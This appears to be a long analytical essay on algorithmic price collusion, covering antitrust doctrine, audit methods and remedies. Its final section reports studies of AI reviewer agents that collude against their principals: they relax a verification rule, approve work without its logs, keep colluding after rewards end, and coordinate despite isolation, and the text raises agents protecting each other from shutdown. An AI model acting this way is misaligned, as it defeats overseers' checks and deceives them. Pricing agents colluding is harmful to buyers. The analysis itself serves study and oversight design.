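Neither ruling applies to two sellers whose separate programs learn to collude by watching public prices. Under *Gibson*, competitors don't form an agreement by independently buying the same software, so they certainly don't form one by independently buying different software. In *Cornish-Adebiyi*, the inference of agreement depends on a common vendor, confidential data and hotels that knew what the others were supplying. Harrington's booksellers have none of these. The Third Circuit wrote that AI can let competitors coordinate without communicating with each other, but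 it was describing coordination through shared software.

The plus factors do not help prove an agreement either. Every seller would like to earn more than the competitive profit, so a motive proves little. Declining to undercut a rival is not against a seller's interest once the rival's program has learned to retaliate against price cuts. There is no evidence of a traditional conspiracy, because the owners have exchanged no assurances and may not know of each other's programs.

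A harder case lies between separate learners and a data-pooling hub. Two petrol stations might let the same supplier set their prices with a program that uses only public data. *Gibson* suggests that this is lawful if they chose the supplier independently. But the Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether a firm restrains trade when it gives a third party binding control over its prices, rather than taking its advice.

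A language model shared by competitors could also become the hub of a conspiracy. Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, raised this possibility on its behalf in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*. Many AI providers train their models on what users type, unless the user opts out. Glad thinks a model could serve as a hub if competitors feed it confidential prices and each understands that its data will shape the advice the others receive. The agents in the GPT-4 experiments described earlier could not have passed information to each other this way, because Fish and colleagues used a service that keeps users' queries out of training.

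### Concerted practices in the European Union

The European Union's rule is somewhat broader. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits both agreements between firms and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. In a 1972 case about dye manufacturers, the EU's Court of Justice said that firms engage in a concerted practice when they knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, without going as far as an agreement.

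Even this broader concept does not cover conscious parallelism. In a 1975 case about sugar producers, the court held that every firm must decide its market conduct independently. A firm may still adapt intelligently to what its competitors do or seem likely to do, but it may not have direct or indirect contact with them that influences their conduct or reveals its own plans. In a 1993 case about wood pulp, the court ruled that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if no other explanation is plausible.

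The *Eturas* case of 2016 shows how little contact can be enough for collusion when software is involved. Travel agencies in Lithuania sold trips through a shared online booking system called E-TURAS. In 2009 its administrator sent the agencies a message through the system saying that it would cap online discounts at 3 percent, and then changed the software to apply the cap. An agency could still give a larger discount, but only by taking extra technical steps. The agencies had not discussed the cap with each other.

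The Court of Justice held that a national court could presume that an agency took part in a concerted practice if the agency knew the content of the message and did nothing. The agency could rebut this presumption by publicly distancing itself from the cap, reporting it to the authorities, or offering other evidence, such as a record of regularly giving larger discounts. But the court held that the administrator's sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it, so the authorities needed other evidence that the agency knew its content.

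The reasoning resembles what the Atlantic City guests allege. In both cases, the competitors dealt only with a software provider, departing from its settings took extra effort, and liability depends on what each firm knew about the others. But the Lithuanian agencies had received an explicit statement of the common policy, while the hotel guests ask a court to infer one from how the product works.

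*Eturas* does not cover pricing agents that learn separately. A Q-learning agent that cuts its price after a rival's cut sends no message that its owner could read and reject. It adapts to its competitor's behaviour, which the 1975 judgment allows. A firm could still create contact with competitors by talking about its software. Fish and colleagues cite a prominent US law firm that advises clients to disclose nothing publicly about their pricing algorithms, because regulators might treat the disclosure as communication with competitors.

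### Intent in civil and criminal cases

The hotel guests are suing for damages, and civil plaintiffs do not have to show that anyone meant to harm buyers. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court said that either an unlawful purpose or an anticompetitive effect can establish a civil violation, provided there was an agreement.

The same statute carries prison sentences, and in criminal cases *Gypsum* also requires proof of intent. Makers of plasterboard had been telephoning each other to check what prices they were offering to particular customers. The trial judge told the jury that if these calls had the effect of raising or stabilising prices, the law presumed that the companies had intended that result. The Supreme Court rejected this instruction because intent is an element of the crime, and a jury may not simply presume it from an effect on prices. The prosecution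 need only prove that the defendants knew their conduct would probably restrain competition, not that they wanted it to.

In practice, prosecutors who can prove price-fixing need to show little more about intent. Ezrachi and Stucke report that lower courts ask only whether an agreement existed and whether the defendant knowingly joined it, regardless of motive. Glad likewise describes a Sherman Act violation as a general intent crime. The defendant must have acted intentionally but need not have known that the act was criminal, so a lawyer's approval is no defence.

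When programs collude autonomously, *Gypsum* bars a conviction that rests on inferring the owners' intent from high prices. Better evidence of intent would not be enough either, without proof of an agreement. Suppose an owner reads the academic literature, recognises that the program is punishing a rival's price cuts, and writes in an email that this is excellent news. The email proves that the owner knew what the program was doing and even wanted it, but not that the owner agreed on anything with the rival. It could help prosecutors only as proof of motive, alongside evidence of contact between the two.

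### Who answers for what an agent has learned

Courts have had little sympathy for firms that disclaim responsibility for what their employees did. In a 1972 case against the Hilton hotel chain, the Ninth Circuit upheld an antitrust conviction although the employee responsible had violated company policy and direct instructions. The company was liable for acts within the scope of the employee's job. A firm might make a similar argument about a program, saying that it never told the program to collude and should not be responsible for what the program learned on its own.

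European officials have extended this approach to software. Mondaq's *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence and Joint Conduct* quotes Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, as saying in 2017 that firms must build pricing algorithms "in a way that doesn't allow them to collude". The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare an algorithm to an employee or outside consultant who works under the firm's direction or control, so the firm remains liable for what the algorithm does.

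In *VM Remonts* (2016), the Court of Justice set out a more detailed test for when a firm is liable for the conduct of an outside supplier it does not control. A consultant in Latvia had helped one company prepare a bid for a public contract and then used that bid to prepare the bids of two competitors. A company that hires such a consultant is liable if it knew of the consultant's anticompetitive aims and intended to contribute to them. It is also liable if it could reasonably have foreseen the anticompetitive conduct and was prepared to accept the risk. As experiments on algorithmic collusion become better known, firms will find it harder to say that they could not have foreseen it.

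But attributing a program's conduct to the firm that uses it does not by itself make autonomous collusion unlawful, because a prosecutor must still show an agreement. If a court treats everything the program does as the firm's own conduct, the firm has only watched its rival's prices and responded to them, which a human manager may lawfully do.

Attribution matters more when an agent does something that would be unlawful for a person. In *Can Machines Commit Crimes Under U.S. Antitrust Laws?*, Asil and Wollmann (2024) consider a language model that contacts a competing firm's pricing manager, proposes to collude, and raises its price once the manager accepts. They argue that this satisfies the requirements for agreement and intent, and that both firms and the manager could be criminally liable. In their scenario, however, a human knowingly agreed. If two agents made the same deal by email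 and no person read it, the emails would contain an explicit exchange of promises, but a court would have to decide whether that exchange counted as a meeting of minds between the firms.

Glad argues that "intent travels with the human decision" to contribute to a system and rely on it, so intent depends on what people knew and what they did with that knowledge, not on who wrote the code. This clearly covers an executive who sends an agent to coordinate with competitors. It is less clear how it would apply to one who asked only for profit and never looked at the agent's correspondence. US criminal law treats people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it, so refusing to look would not always protect the executive.

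In the best-known line of the speech, Glad said that "the model did it" is "not compliance". He was talking about companies' programmes for preventing antitrust violations, and meant that a firm cannot claim to have a serious one if nobody there understands its pricing software. He also said he was not announcing a theory for bringing charges or making legal doctrine. As a statement about liability, the line would be right for a firm whose agent carried out an agreement. But Harrington's booksellers would still have a good defence that nobody agreed to anything.

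### Prompts and reasoning as evidence

Prosecutors may find more written evidence in these cases than in a traditional cartel. Glad notes that every query to a language model leaves a log and every settings change has a time stamp. Engineers, data scientists and account managers can also see how an algorithmic scheme works, and any of them might report it. In January 2026 the Justice Department paid its first reward to an antitrust whistleblower, $1 million for information about bid-rigging in online car auctions.

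A prompt's value as evidence depends on its content. An instruction to hold the price that managers settled on with a competitor would be close to direct evidence of an agreement. An instruction to avoid price wars shows only that the firm wants prices to stay high, which is lawful. The prompts in Fish and colleagues' experiments asked for long-run profit without suggesting collusion, yet the agents set supracompetitive prices. Prosecutors looking for incriminating prompts in such a case would find none. Records of how the firm chose its prompt might be more useful, particularly if it had compared several and kept the one that made competitors' prices rise.

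The text that an agent writes before setting a price is harder to interpret. Fish and colleagues describe the intentions of language models as opaque even to the people who build and use them. In Lee and Park's comparison of nine models, the most collusive one reported its cooperative intent accurately but gave an unfaithful account of how it reached its prices. A court that relied on such text could also convict the wrong firm, since the DeepSeek agents in Lee's experiment wrote about collusion most often but kept their prices fairly low.

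Even accurate reasoning text does not record any person's state of mind, but it becomes evidence about the firm once someone there reads it. If a manager sees week after week that the agent is holding its price to keep a competitor from retaliating, and leaves it running, the logs show that the manager knew how the agent was keeping the price up. As with the owner's email, this proves that the manager knew about conduct that is lawful without an agreement.

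Reasoning text could help a prosecutor more if it showed that agents used price changes as messages. In 1992 the Justice Department sued eight US airlines over a shared computer system in which they posted planned fare increases. According to the government, an airline would negotiate by announcing an increase for a future date, waiting to see whether the others matched it, and revising or withdrawing it if they did not. The airlines settled, so no court decided whether the government was right. Prosecutors could make a similar argument if a pricing agent wrote in its notes that it had raised its price for an hour to invite its rival to follow, and the rival's notes recorded the invitation and its acceptance. They would have written evidence of the offer and acceptance that Posner described in 1969, but would still need to persuade a court that an exchange between two programs was an agreement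 between their owners.

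## Rules that do not require an agreement

If the law judged pricing programs by how they behave, nobody would have to show that two of them had made an agreement. Harrington argues that courts insist on an agreement because they cannot see a manager's strategy. When one petrol station raises its price and another follows, the second may be accepting an invitation to collude, or both may be paying more for crude oil. Courts therefore look for communication, which leaves evidence. A program's strategy is easier to observe because an investigator can run the program and see what it does.

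In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi (2026) likewise argues that the reasons for tolerating tacit collusion between people do not apply to algorithms. Sethi believes existing antitrust law can cover tacit collusion by algorithms. Harrington thinks Section 1 of the Sherman Act cannot, and would rely on the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition".

### Innocent firms and lost efficiencies

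Any such rule will condemn some programs that compete. Harrington proposes judging a rule by its likelihood ratio, the chance that it condemns a collusive program divided by the chance that it condemns a competitive one. Suppose a rule condemns 80 percent of collusive programs and 4 percent of competitive ones, a ratio of 20. If 50 of the 1,000 programs in use are collusive, the rule condemns 40 of them and 38 competitive ones, so almost half of the programs it condemns are competitive.

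Firms might also give up useful software to avoid the risk of liability. Harrington replies that the main benefits of pricing programs are better estimates of demand, faster adjustment to market conditions and prices tailored to individual customers, and that none of these depends on influencing what rivals charge later. Tailored prices also make collusion harder, because rivals cannot easily monitor them. This reply is less convincing for programs that read rivals' prices, because a seller needs that information both to compete and to punish rivals for cutting prices.

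Turner and Breyer's objection that a court can hardly order a firm to ignore its rivals' reactions still stands. Whether it also applies to software depends on how precisely a rule can distinguish punishing a rival from competing with it.

### Feeding a program price histories

Harrington proposes a per se ban on pricing algorithms that use a reward-punishment scheme. An authority could look for such a scheme in the code, which might work for a Q-table but not for a large neural network. Otherwise, it would feed the program invented price histories and record the prices it sets.

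Harrington's example has two sellers and two prices. Each seller earns 2 if both charge the low price and 4 if both charge the high one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 6 and the other earns 1. If each seller sets its price based only on the previous period's prices, there are only four histories to test.

| Program | Both were high | Only the rival was low | Only this seller was low | Both were low |
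|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Always high | High | High | High | High |
| Grim trigger | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Pavlov | High | Low | Low | High |
| Tit-for-tat | High | Low | High | Low |

In this simple market, Harrington would ban any program whose price depends on the rival's previous price, which rules out the last three programs. "Always high" is allowed because a rival could undercut it without consequences, though buyers pay just as much as long as no rival does.

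The ban also covers Pavlov, a punishment that does not deter price cuts here. A seller that cuts its price against Pavlov gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in the next period, so the cut is profitable with any discounting. This contradicts Harrington's claim that Pavlov is stable if the sellers care enough about future profits. Grim trigger does deter cuts here if the discount factor is at least one half.

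Harrington does not recommend this rule for real markets, where competitive sellers also respond to rivals' prices. The logit market shows how an authority might distinguish collusive responses from competitive ones. In the table, the tested program last charged 1.78. The middle column gives the average response of Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning agents, and the last column gives the most profitable price for a seller that expects its rival to repeat its last price.

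| Rival's last price | Colluding program's next price | Competitive reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.61 |
| 1.74 | 1.54 | 1.59 |
| 1.43 | 1.54 | 1.46 |

When a rival cuts its price by 0.04, a competitive seller lowers its price by about 0.02, while the colluding program lowers its price by 0.24. A deep cut is less revealing because the competitive seller then charges even less than the colluding one. The authority should therefore test responses to small cuts and prohibit those that are far out of proportion. A firm could obey this order and still compete with its rivals' prices.

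A simpler rule would keep rivals' prices out of the pricing program altogether. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) supports such limits, because collusion in its simulations depended strongly on the information that the algorithms used to set prices. But Courthoud's Q-learning agents reached high prices without seeing their rivals' prices. A firm following this rule also could not match a competitor's discount.

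Harrington also called for research into which properties distinguish collusive programs from competitive ones. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, do this for programs that have stopped learning. They query the programs in every possible state and draw an arrow from each pair of prices to the pair that follows. With three prices, there are nine pairs. In their competitive example, all nine lead straight to the competitive price. In their collusive examples, seven of the nine lead first to a low price for both sellers, and only then to the high price.

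They then measured such bottlenecks and detours in 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs with 15 prices each. The three main measures had correlations of 0.57 to 0.67 with the profit gain, in absolute value. An authority could calculate them without knowing costs, demand or even which prices are high. Even a correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, so the measures are good enough for choosing whom to investigate but not for a per se ban. The method also misses grim trigger, because prices never return to the high level after a punishment. It classes 28 equilibria in the three-price market as competitive, but 27 of them contain a collusive strategy of this kind.

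*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) points out that investigators testing a complex program can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs it might receive. A firm could also hide collusive behaviour from the test, as Volkswagen hid its diesel cars' true emissions.

### Auditing for regret

Hartline and colleagues would instead audit the data a program records while selling. They treat a seller as plausibly non-collusive if its swap regret is low, meaning it would have earned little more by replacing some of its prices with others.

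The auditor can estimate what other prices would have earned only if the program occasionally tries them. Suppose it charges 1.66 at random in 2 percent of periods. The auditor multiplies each profit earned at that price by 50 and counts every other period as zero, which gives the right average over time. If two sellers are holding the monopoly price of 1.92, the auditor will find that 1.66 would have earned 0.412 per period instead of 0.337, and the program will clearly fail the audit with a regret of 0.074 per period.

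The audit in effect requires each seller to ignore its rivals' reactions when setting prices. This need not push prices down to marginal cost, which was Turner's fear, because a seller in this market passes at the competitive price of 1.47, well above its cost of 1.

The auditor also needs to know the seller's costs. A seller passes if its regret is low for at least one cost the auditor considers possible. If the product cost about 1.53 to make, 1.92 would be the best reply to a rival's price of 1.92, so an auditor who could not rule out that cost would have to pass both sellers. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, found the same problem with Q-learning sellers, whose high prices failed the audit when the range of possible costs was narrow and passed when it was wide. They suggest investigating what costs are reasonable in the market, which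 brings back some of the case-by-case inquiry that a per se rule is meant to avoid. Sellers can also pass by ignoring information that would have led them to charge less.

The 2025 version no longer requires a program to try every price, and assumes the worst about prices it has not tried. It also supports using swap regret rather than ordinary regret, because a seller can manipulate some programs that minimise ordinary regret into charging high prices, and both sellers will still pass an audit based on ordinary regret.

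The audit may need a great deal of data. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a test that passes programs with regret up to r and fails those with more than 2r. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the number of periods that is enough grows in proportion to

(k × p_max / (m × r))²

where k is the number of possible prices, p_max is the highest of them and m is the lowest probability with which the program tries any price. Halving r quadruples the data. Doubling the number of prices requires about 16 times as much if the program spends the same share of its time experimenting, because it then tries each price half as often.

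### Retraining one program alone

Courthoud's test assumes that two programs learn to collude by training together, so one that retrains alone should find a way to exploit its partner. The investigator freezes one program, resets the other's exploration to its starting level and lets it learn again. In Courthoud's simulations, retrained programs earned more when the pair had been colluding. When the frozen program always charged the competitive price, the retrained one found nothing better than its old strategy.

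Courthoud considers this test impractical because retraining is expensive for the firm, and the authority would have to stop every other program in the market from learning in the meantime. Courthoud therefore tried retraining an agent on its own past data, using its most recent experience of each price in each situation. If the agent had been colluding, it chose more competitive prices after retraining, but in the standard market its profits were not significantly higher. Courthoud suspects that the agent had fitted its new strategy too closely to a small set of data.

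The test also misses the most stable collusion. If each program's strategy is already a best reply to the other's, retraining cannot find a more profitable one. Both strategies were best replies in about half of Calvano and colleagues' sessions. The table compares the three tests on markets with high prices, assuming that the auditor knows the sellers' costs and that the price histories differ only in the rival's prices.

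| How the sellers behave | Price histories | Regret audit | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both punish cuts, and neither has a better reply | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Neither has a memory or has learned to undercut | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Each punishes only its own price cuts | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| One prices at random, the other minimises regret | Probably missed | Caught | Caught |

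The regret audit catches the most, but this is an advantage only if collusion is defined by its outcome. Harrington defines collusion as mutual deterrence, and under that definition, fining the sellers in the second row would punish them for incompetence.

### What legislators and enforcers have done

New rules have mostly targeted shared software. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy, or coercing anyone to adopt the price it recommends. A common pricing algorithm is any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The Act also makes antitrust suits easier to start because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. It does not cover separate self-learning agents. It would not even cover two sellers that independently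 bought the same program, unless there was conspiracy or coercion.

New York's law on rent-setting software, in force since December 2025, goes further by treating a landlord's knowing or reckless use of certain software as an unlawful agreement in itself. It applies to software that collects data from two or more landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or other lease terms. The law is not limited to confidential data, so it arguably covers a landlord's own learning program that reads rivals' advertised rents. But it describes the software as performing a "coordinating function", which fits a shared service much better, and it applies only to housing.

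The settlement that the Justice Department and RealPage proposed in November 2025 binds only RealPage. The company may not use competitors' nonpublic data when its software recommends a rent, and may train its models on such data only if it is at least 12 months old. It must also change features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' rents, and accept a court-appointed monitor. These terms do not affect programs that each learn on their own using public prices.

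In Europe, *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (Brambilla, 2025) identifies a gap in Article 101 where self-learning programs coordinate prices without human input. The European Commission's September 2026 guidelines on exclusionary abuses are unlikely to fill it, because they concern dominant firms that shut out competitors. Two sellers that keep prices high together are not shutting anyone out, and their high prices may attract new competitors.

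### Remedies tested in simulated markets

A platform can try to break up collusion by changing how it displays products. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied rules that give sellers more exposure when they cut their prices. The simplest version displays only the cheapest product. In the logit market, a seller could then win every buyer by slightly undercutting the others, and the discount factor needed for grim trigger would rise from 0.39 to 0.5. Patient agents would still meet that threshold easily.

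Under the rule, buyers lose the choice between two products. If it worked and the price fell to cost, buyers' surplus would still rise from 0.715 under ordinary competition to 1.00. If the sellers colluded anyway, surplus would be about 0.29, less than the 0.327 that buyers get when they can choose between two products at the monopoly price. Johnson and colleagues' simulations with Q-learning agents suggest that effective rules may have to take past prices into account and favour a seller that has cut its price, so that its rival's retaliation hurts that seller less.

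*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested three remedies, with seven runs each, on two agents that used the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 and the profit prompt from Fish and colleagues. The table shows the profit gains of two sellers that both charge the average price.

| Remedy | Average price | Profit gain at that price | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
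| None | 1.73 | 78% | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 38% | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 13% | 3 of 7 |
| A third seller with random prices | 1.33 | Below competitive | 0 of 7 |

The expected damages work like a fine that grows with the harm. Each period's overcharge adds to a running total, and the agent's profit falls by that total times a probability of detection, which rises with the average price. The agents saw only their reduced profits, and their plans contained no clear sign that they knew about the penalty. A real authority would need to know the competitive and monopoly prices to calculate the penalty.

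The third seller set its prices at random around 1.47 and had the largest effect, but it also added ordinary competition. The right benchmark with three such sellers is 1.38, and Garra notes that prices below that may not be a sensible target. Regulators are also unlikely to open a shop in every market with two sellers.

The governance-graph study, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), also found that enforcement worked better than instructions. Two language model agents sold the same two goods and chose how much of each to produce. Under the enforced regime, one program checked for signs that the agents were dividing the market, and another applied penalties from a published list. The penalties began with a warning, rose to fines of 35 to 100 percent of a round's profit, and ended in temporary suspension. Agents could earn credits towards lower fines by competing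 again.

The researchers ran each regime 90 times, across six combinations of models. Severe collusion occurred in 50 percent of runs without rules, 44 percent with a written ban in the prompt and 6 percent with enforcement. The enforcement program issued 427 fines and 303 warnings but only 12 suspensions.

These results show that penalties can stop agents from dividing a market, but not that buyers paid less. The collusion score measures how far each agent specialises in one good and how concentrated the sales of each good are, and the monitoring program checks for the same signs. In the earlier experiment that the study replicates, each agent often produced about 80 units of its cheaper good and 5 of the other. With that experiment's demand and costs, these quantities give a price of 57.5, below the one-shot equilibrium price of 63.3, yet the outcome would count as severe collusion on the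 study's scale. Total profit was 16 percent lower with enforcement than without rules, but fines account for part of the difference.

Evidence on whether prompts prevent collusion is inconsistent. When Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues added the written ban, the average collusion score of GPT-5 Mini agents rose from 2.93 to 3.60 on a scale from 0 to 4. Keppo and colleagues' agents, which used the same model in a pricing game, cut their prices almost to cost when told to avoid collusion. A regulator therefore could not assume that an instruction that worked in one market would work in another.

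### Certifying agents before use

The case for certifying agents before they set prices is that penalties imposed afterwards come too late to help buyers, and may not deter managers who cannot predict what their programs will learn. Certification would also let firms know in advance what is allowed. If many firms use the same product, its vendor could get one certificate for all of them.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang describe several forms this could take. Sellers might have to prove formally that their program meets a published specification, or have it pass a standard set of tests. Sylvain Chassang and Juan Ortner have proposed attaching a second program, a "pricing wrapper", to ensure that the combination has low regret. However, strict guarantees could exclude some software that prices competitively. Bichler and colleagues found that their summary-reading agents moved close to the competitive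 price when they played each other, but that a simple program built to imitate those agents can have high regret against some sequences of prices.

A certificate for a language model alone would mean little, because prices also depend on the prompt. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an audit must also cover how a firm deploys the model, including what market data it receives. The certificate should therefore apply to the whole configuration, and only after that configuration has been tested against copies of itself and a range of other programs. It should lapse when the firm changes the prompt, the model or the data.

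Programs that keep learning would need continued checks even without such changes. Hartline, Wang and Zhang stress that their audit measures the regret of one particular run, not of the algorithm, so a good result before launch does not guarantee one a year later. Certification tests could filter out programs that punish small price cuts, and regret audits of sales data could then check how the remaining programs behave in use. This approach would suit vendors of specialised pricing software better than small merchants using a general-purpose chatbot, who would need a new certificate every time they rewrote the prompt.

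## Agents that collude against the people they work for

A seller profits when its pricing agent colludes with a competitor's, but a company that has one AI agent check another's work loses if the two cooperate. Suppose a coding agent gets 13 of every 100 tasks wrong and a reviewing agent catches nine in ten of those errors, so that about one faulty task gets through. If the reviewer approves everything, all 13 get through, and the company sees only approvals, just as it would if the work were perfect.

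The company cannot easily judge the program itself, so it relies on the reviewer's independence much as a buyer relies on rivalry between sellers. Unlike a buyer, the company is the principal of both agents, so it can choose their goals, decide what each one sees and limit what they say to each other.

### Drexler's argument

Some plans for using very capable AI systems safely rely on the systems checking one another. A common objection is that the systems would realise they could all do better by cooperating, and would vouch for each other's deceptive answers. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that such collusion is not inevitable, because its success depends on conditions that designers can largely control.

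| Condition | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of one defector | Collusion survives | Collusion fails |
| Aims and histories | Similar | Different or opposed |
| Communication | Free | Restricted |
| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | One-off, with little visible |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Not shared |

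Several of these conditions also affect price collusion. It gets harder with more sellers, and among Q-learning agents that explore randomly, it mostly disappears when the agents have no memory of past prices. Drexler adds that designers have ordinary reasons to prefer the right-hand column, because competing systems produce better proposals, varied critics find more errors, and a fixed model that treats each question separately gives more stable results. Drexler's later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* describes a similar organisation, in which some systems compete to propose plans and others compete to find problems in them. People then choose a plan, and further systems monitor the work.

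The success of collusion probably depends most on whether a single defector can stop it. If one critic can expose a deceptive plan, the colluders need every critic to stay silent. If ten critics each have a 90 percent chance of staying silent and decide independently, the chance that all ten stay silent is about 35 percent. If they are copies of one model and always decide alike, the chance is 90 percent.

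Independence is hard to ensure when systems have had similar training. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models in games such as picking the same answer as another player without communicating. The models often did as well as people or better, and models from the same family coordinated better than mixed groups. This supports the objection to Drexler. However, the models did badly when the obvious choice depended on culture, and more reasoning did not help. Agreeing on an answer is also much easier than sustaining a deception, in which each system has to work out what the other is hiding.

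Collusion is harder to prevent when AI systems share an interest. A critic rewarded for every error it reports has a reason to speak up, and another system can persuade it to stay silent only by offering something in return. But two systems that both aim to avoid being shut down might protect each other without any bargain. Training them with opposed rewards does not guarantee that they will end up with opposed aims.

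Drexler also assumes that designers can restrict what information reaches each system. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in the 2026 OpenAI incident, agents the company had meant to isolate from one another coordinated anyway. Drexler's argument gives good reason to think that collusion is avoidable, but a company would still have to show that its own arrangement avoids it.

### A rule that two agents cannot follow

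*Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) studies two language model agents in a setting with most of the conditions that make collusion easier. The agents work together for ten episodes and remember everything. In each episode, each agent does a task, such as checking a short program for bugs. The agents then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work.

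The rule lets an agent accept only if it has received the complete log of the other's work. But the logs are thousands of characters long, and an agent can send only about a thousand characters per episode. An agent that follows the rule must therefore always reject.

The reward favours accepting the work. Both agents earn 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was correct, regardless of the evidence behind the verdict. In Luo and colleagues' runs, the work was correct about 87 percent of the time, so each agent earns an average of 2.6 points per episode if both reject, 10 if only one accepts and 17.4 if both accept.

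Agents usually start by following the rule and rejecting a partner's work if it comes without the raw log. When an agent learns from feedback that the rejected work was correct, it writes itself a private note that relaxes the rule, such as "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". Soon both agents accept work without the log, which Shi and colleagues count as collusion. They found it in 94 percent of runs across ten models.

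Greater ability did not prevent collusion. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues used to compare models, Gemma 4 31B colluded in 14 percent of episodes, the lowest share, and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 85 percent, the highest. Claude Opus 4.6, which solved the most tasks, colluded in 82 percent.

Luo and colleagues show that the incentive to accept grows as agents get better at their tasks. Let p be the chance that the partner's work is correct. A correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one costs 1, with an extra penalty λ for accepting faulty work. Accepting without evidence still pays more than rejecting if

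λ < (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

At p = 0.87, the penalty has to exceed about 11 to remove the incentive. At p = 0.99, it has to exceed 196.

Unlike price collusion, this behaviour needs no threat to sustain it, because accepting leaves an agent better off whatever the other agent does. It would therefore not count as collusion under Harrington's definition. It is at most weak collusion under Foxabbott and colleagues' definition, because following the rule is not an equilibrium.

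How much the principal loses is also debatable. Without training against collusion, agents accepted faulty work in 10.5 percent of their verdicts. But a real company might prefer those agents to ones that reject all work, including the 87 percent that is correct. The behaviour is more worrying if it continues after the reason for it has gone.

### What kept the collusion going

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this with three models and a shorter exchange of messages. For each model, Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs when both agents had accepted without the log for the second time. Each pair then resumed from its saved history several times, with a different change each time. The table shows how often both agents kept accepting.

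| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, with a notice to the agents | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty for accepting without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and all memory is gone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

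Pairs that had never received rewards did not collude, so the reward was needed to start the collusion but not to continue it. Explicitly telling the agents that rewards had ended made little difference for two of the models. These rates may overstate how persistent collusion generally is, because Cahyono selected pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes. In a small test with database searches instead of code, GPT-6-Luna pairs colluded in only 1 of 25 episodes after being told that rewards had ended.

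Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh copy with no memory. When the reward had stopped, the newcomer always rejected, which ended the pair's collusion. But the remaining agent still accepted without the log in 73 percent of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99 percent with DeepSeek and 56 percent with Gemini. An agent playing tit-for-tat would have started rejecting too when the newcomer rejected. This agent seems to have learned that a summary is enough evidence, whoever its partner is.

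When the reward continued, the newcomer learned to accept too, and collusion often returned within five episodes. It returned in 13 of 15 runs for Gemini, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were new, and in 15 of 30 runs for GPT-6-Luna, compared with 2 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always colluded within five episodes, even when both agents were new.

Collusion often returned even when the newcomer used a different model. Across all six pairings of different models, it returned in 69 of 90 runs with one experienced agent and in 38 of 90 with two new agents. This is evidence against relying on different models alone to prevent collusion. However, Drexler's proposal also calls for agents with different aims, and these agents shared a reward.

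The collusion persisted through the agents' memory, but each model relied on different parts of it. After the reward stopped, deleting past messages ended collusion between GPT-6-Luna agents, reduced it to 45 percent for Gemini and had no effect on DeepSeek. Deleting the agents' private notes had much less effect on GPT-6-Luna and Gemini, and none on DeepSeek. In a small test, GPT-6-Luna agents that could remember only their last five episodes gradually stopped colluding as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. A company that resets only part of its agents' memory could leave the collusion in place.

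Of the remedies that left memory intact, making the rule possible to follow was the most reliable. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs could now be sent, and planted errors in one agent's work. The other agent accepted the faulty work in none of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna or DeepSeek, and in 2 of 45 with Gemini. With a full log, an agent can check whether the work is correct, so it no longer has to choose between the rule and the reward. The test does not show whether the agents would again reject work if a log later failed to arrive.

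When a company cannot remove the cause of collusion, it may be able to train agents to resist it. Luo and colleagues trained a Qwen model with a reward that depended on the evidence for a verdict. The agent lost a point for accepting work without the log, even if the work was correct, but lost nothing for rejecting work without it. The share of collusive episodes fell from 65 to 1 percent, with no detectable change in how many tasks the agents solved. When paired with an untrained partner, a trained agent accepted work without the log in only 8.5 percent of its verdicts.

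### Why Q-learning sellers stop when the partner changes

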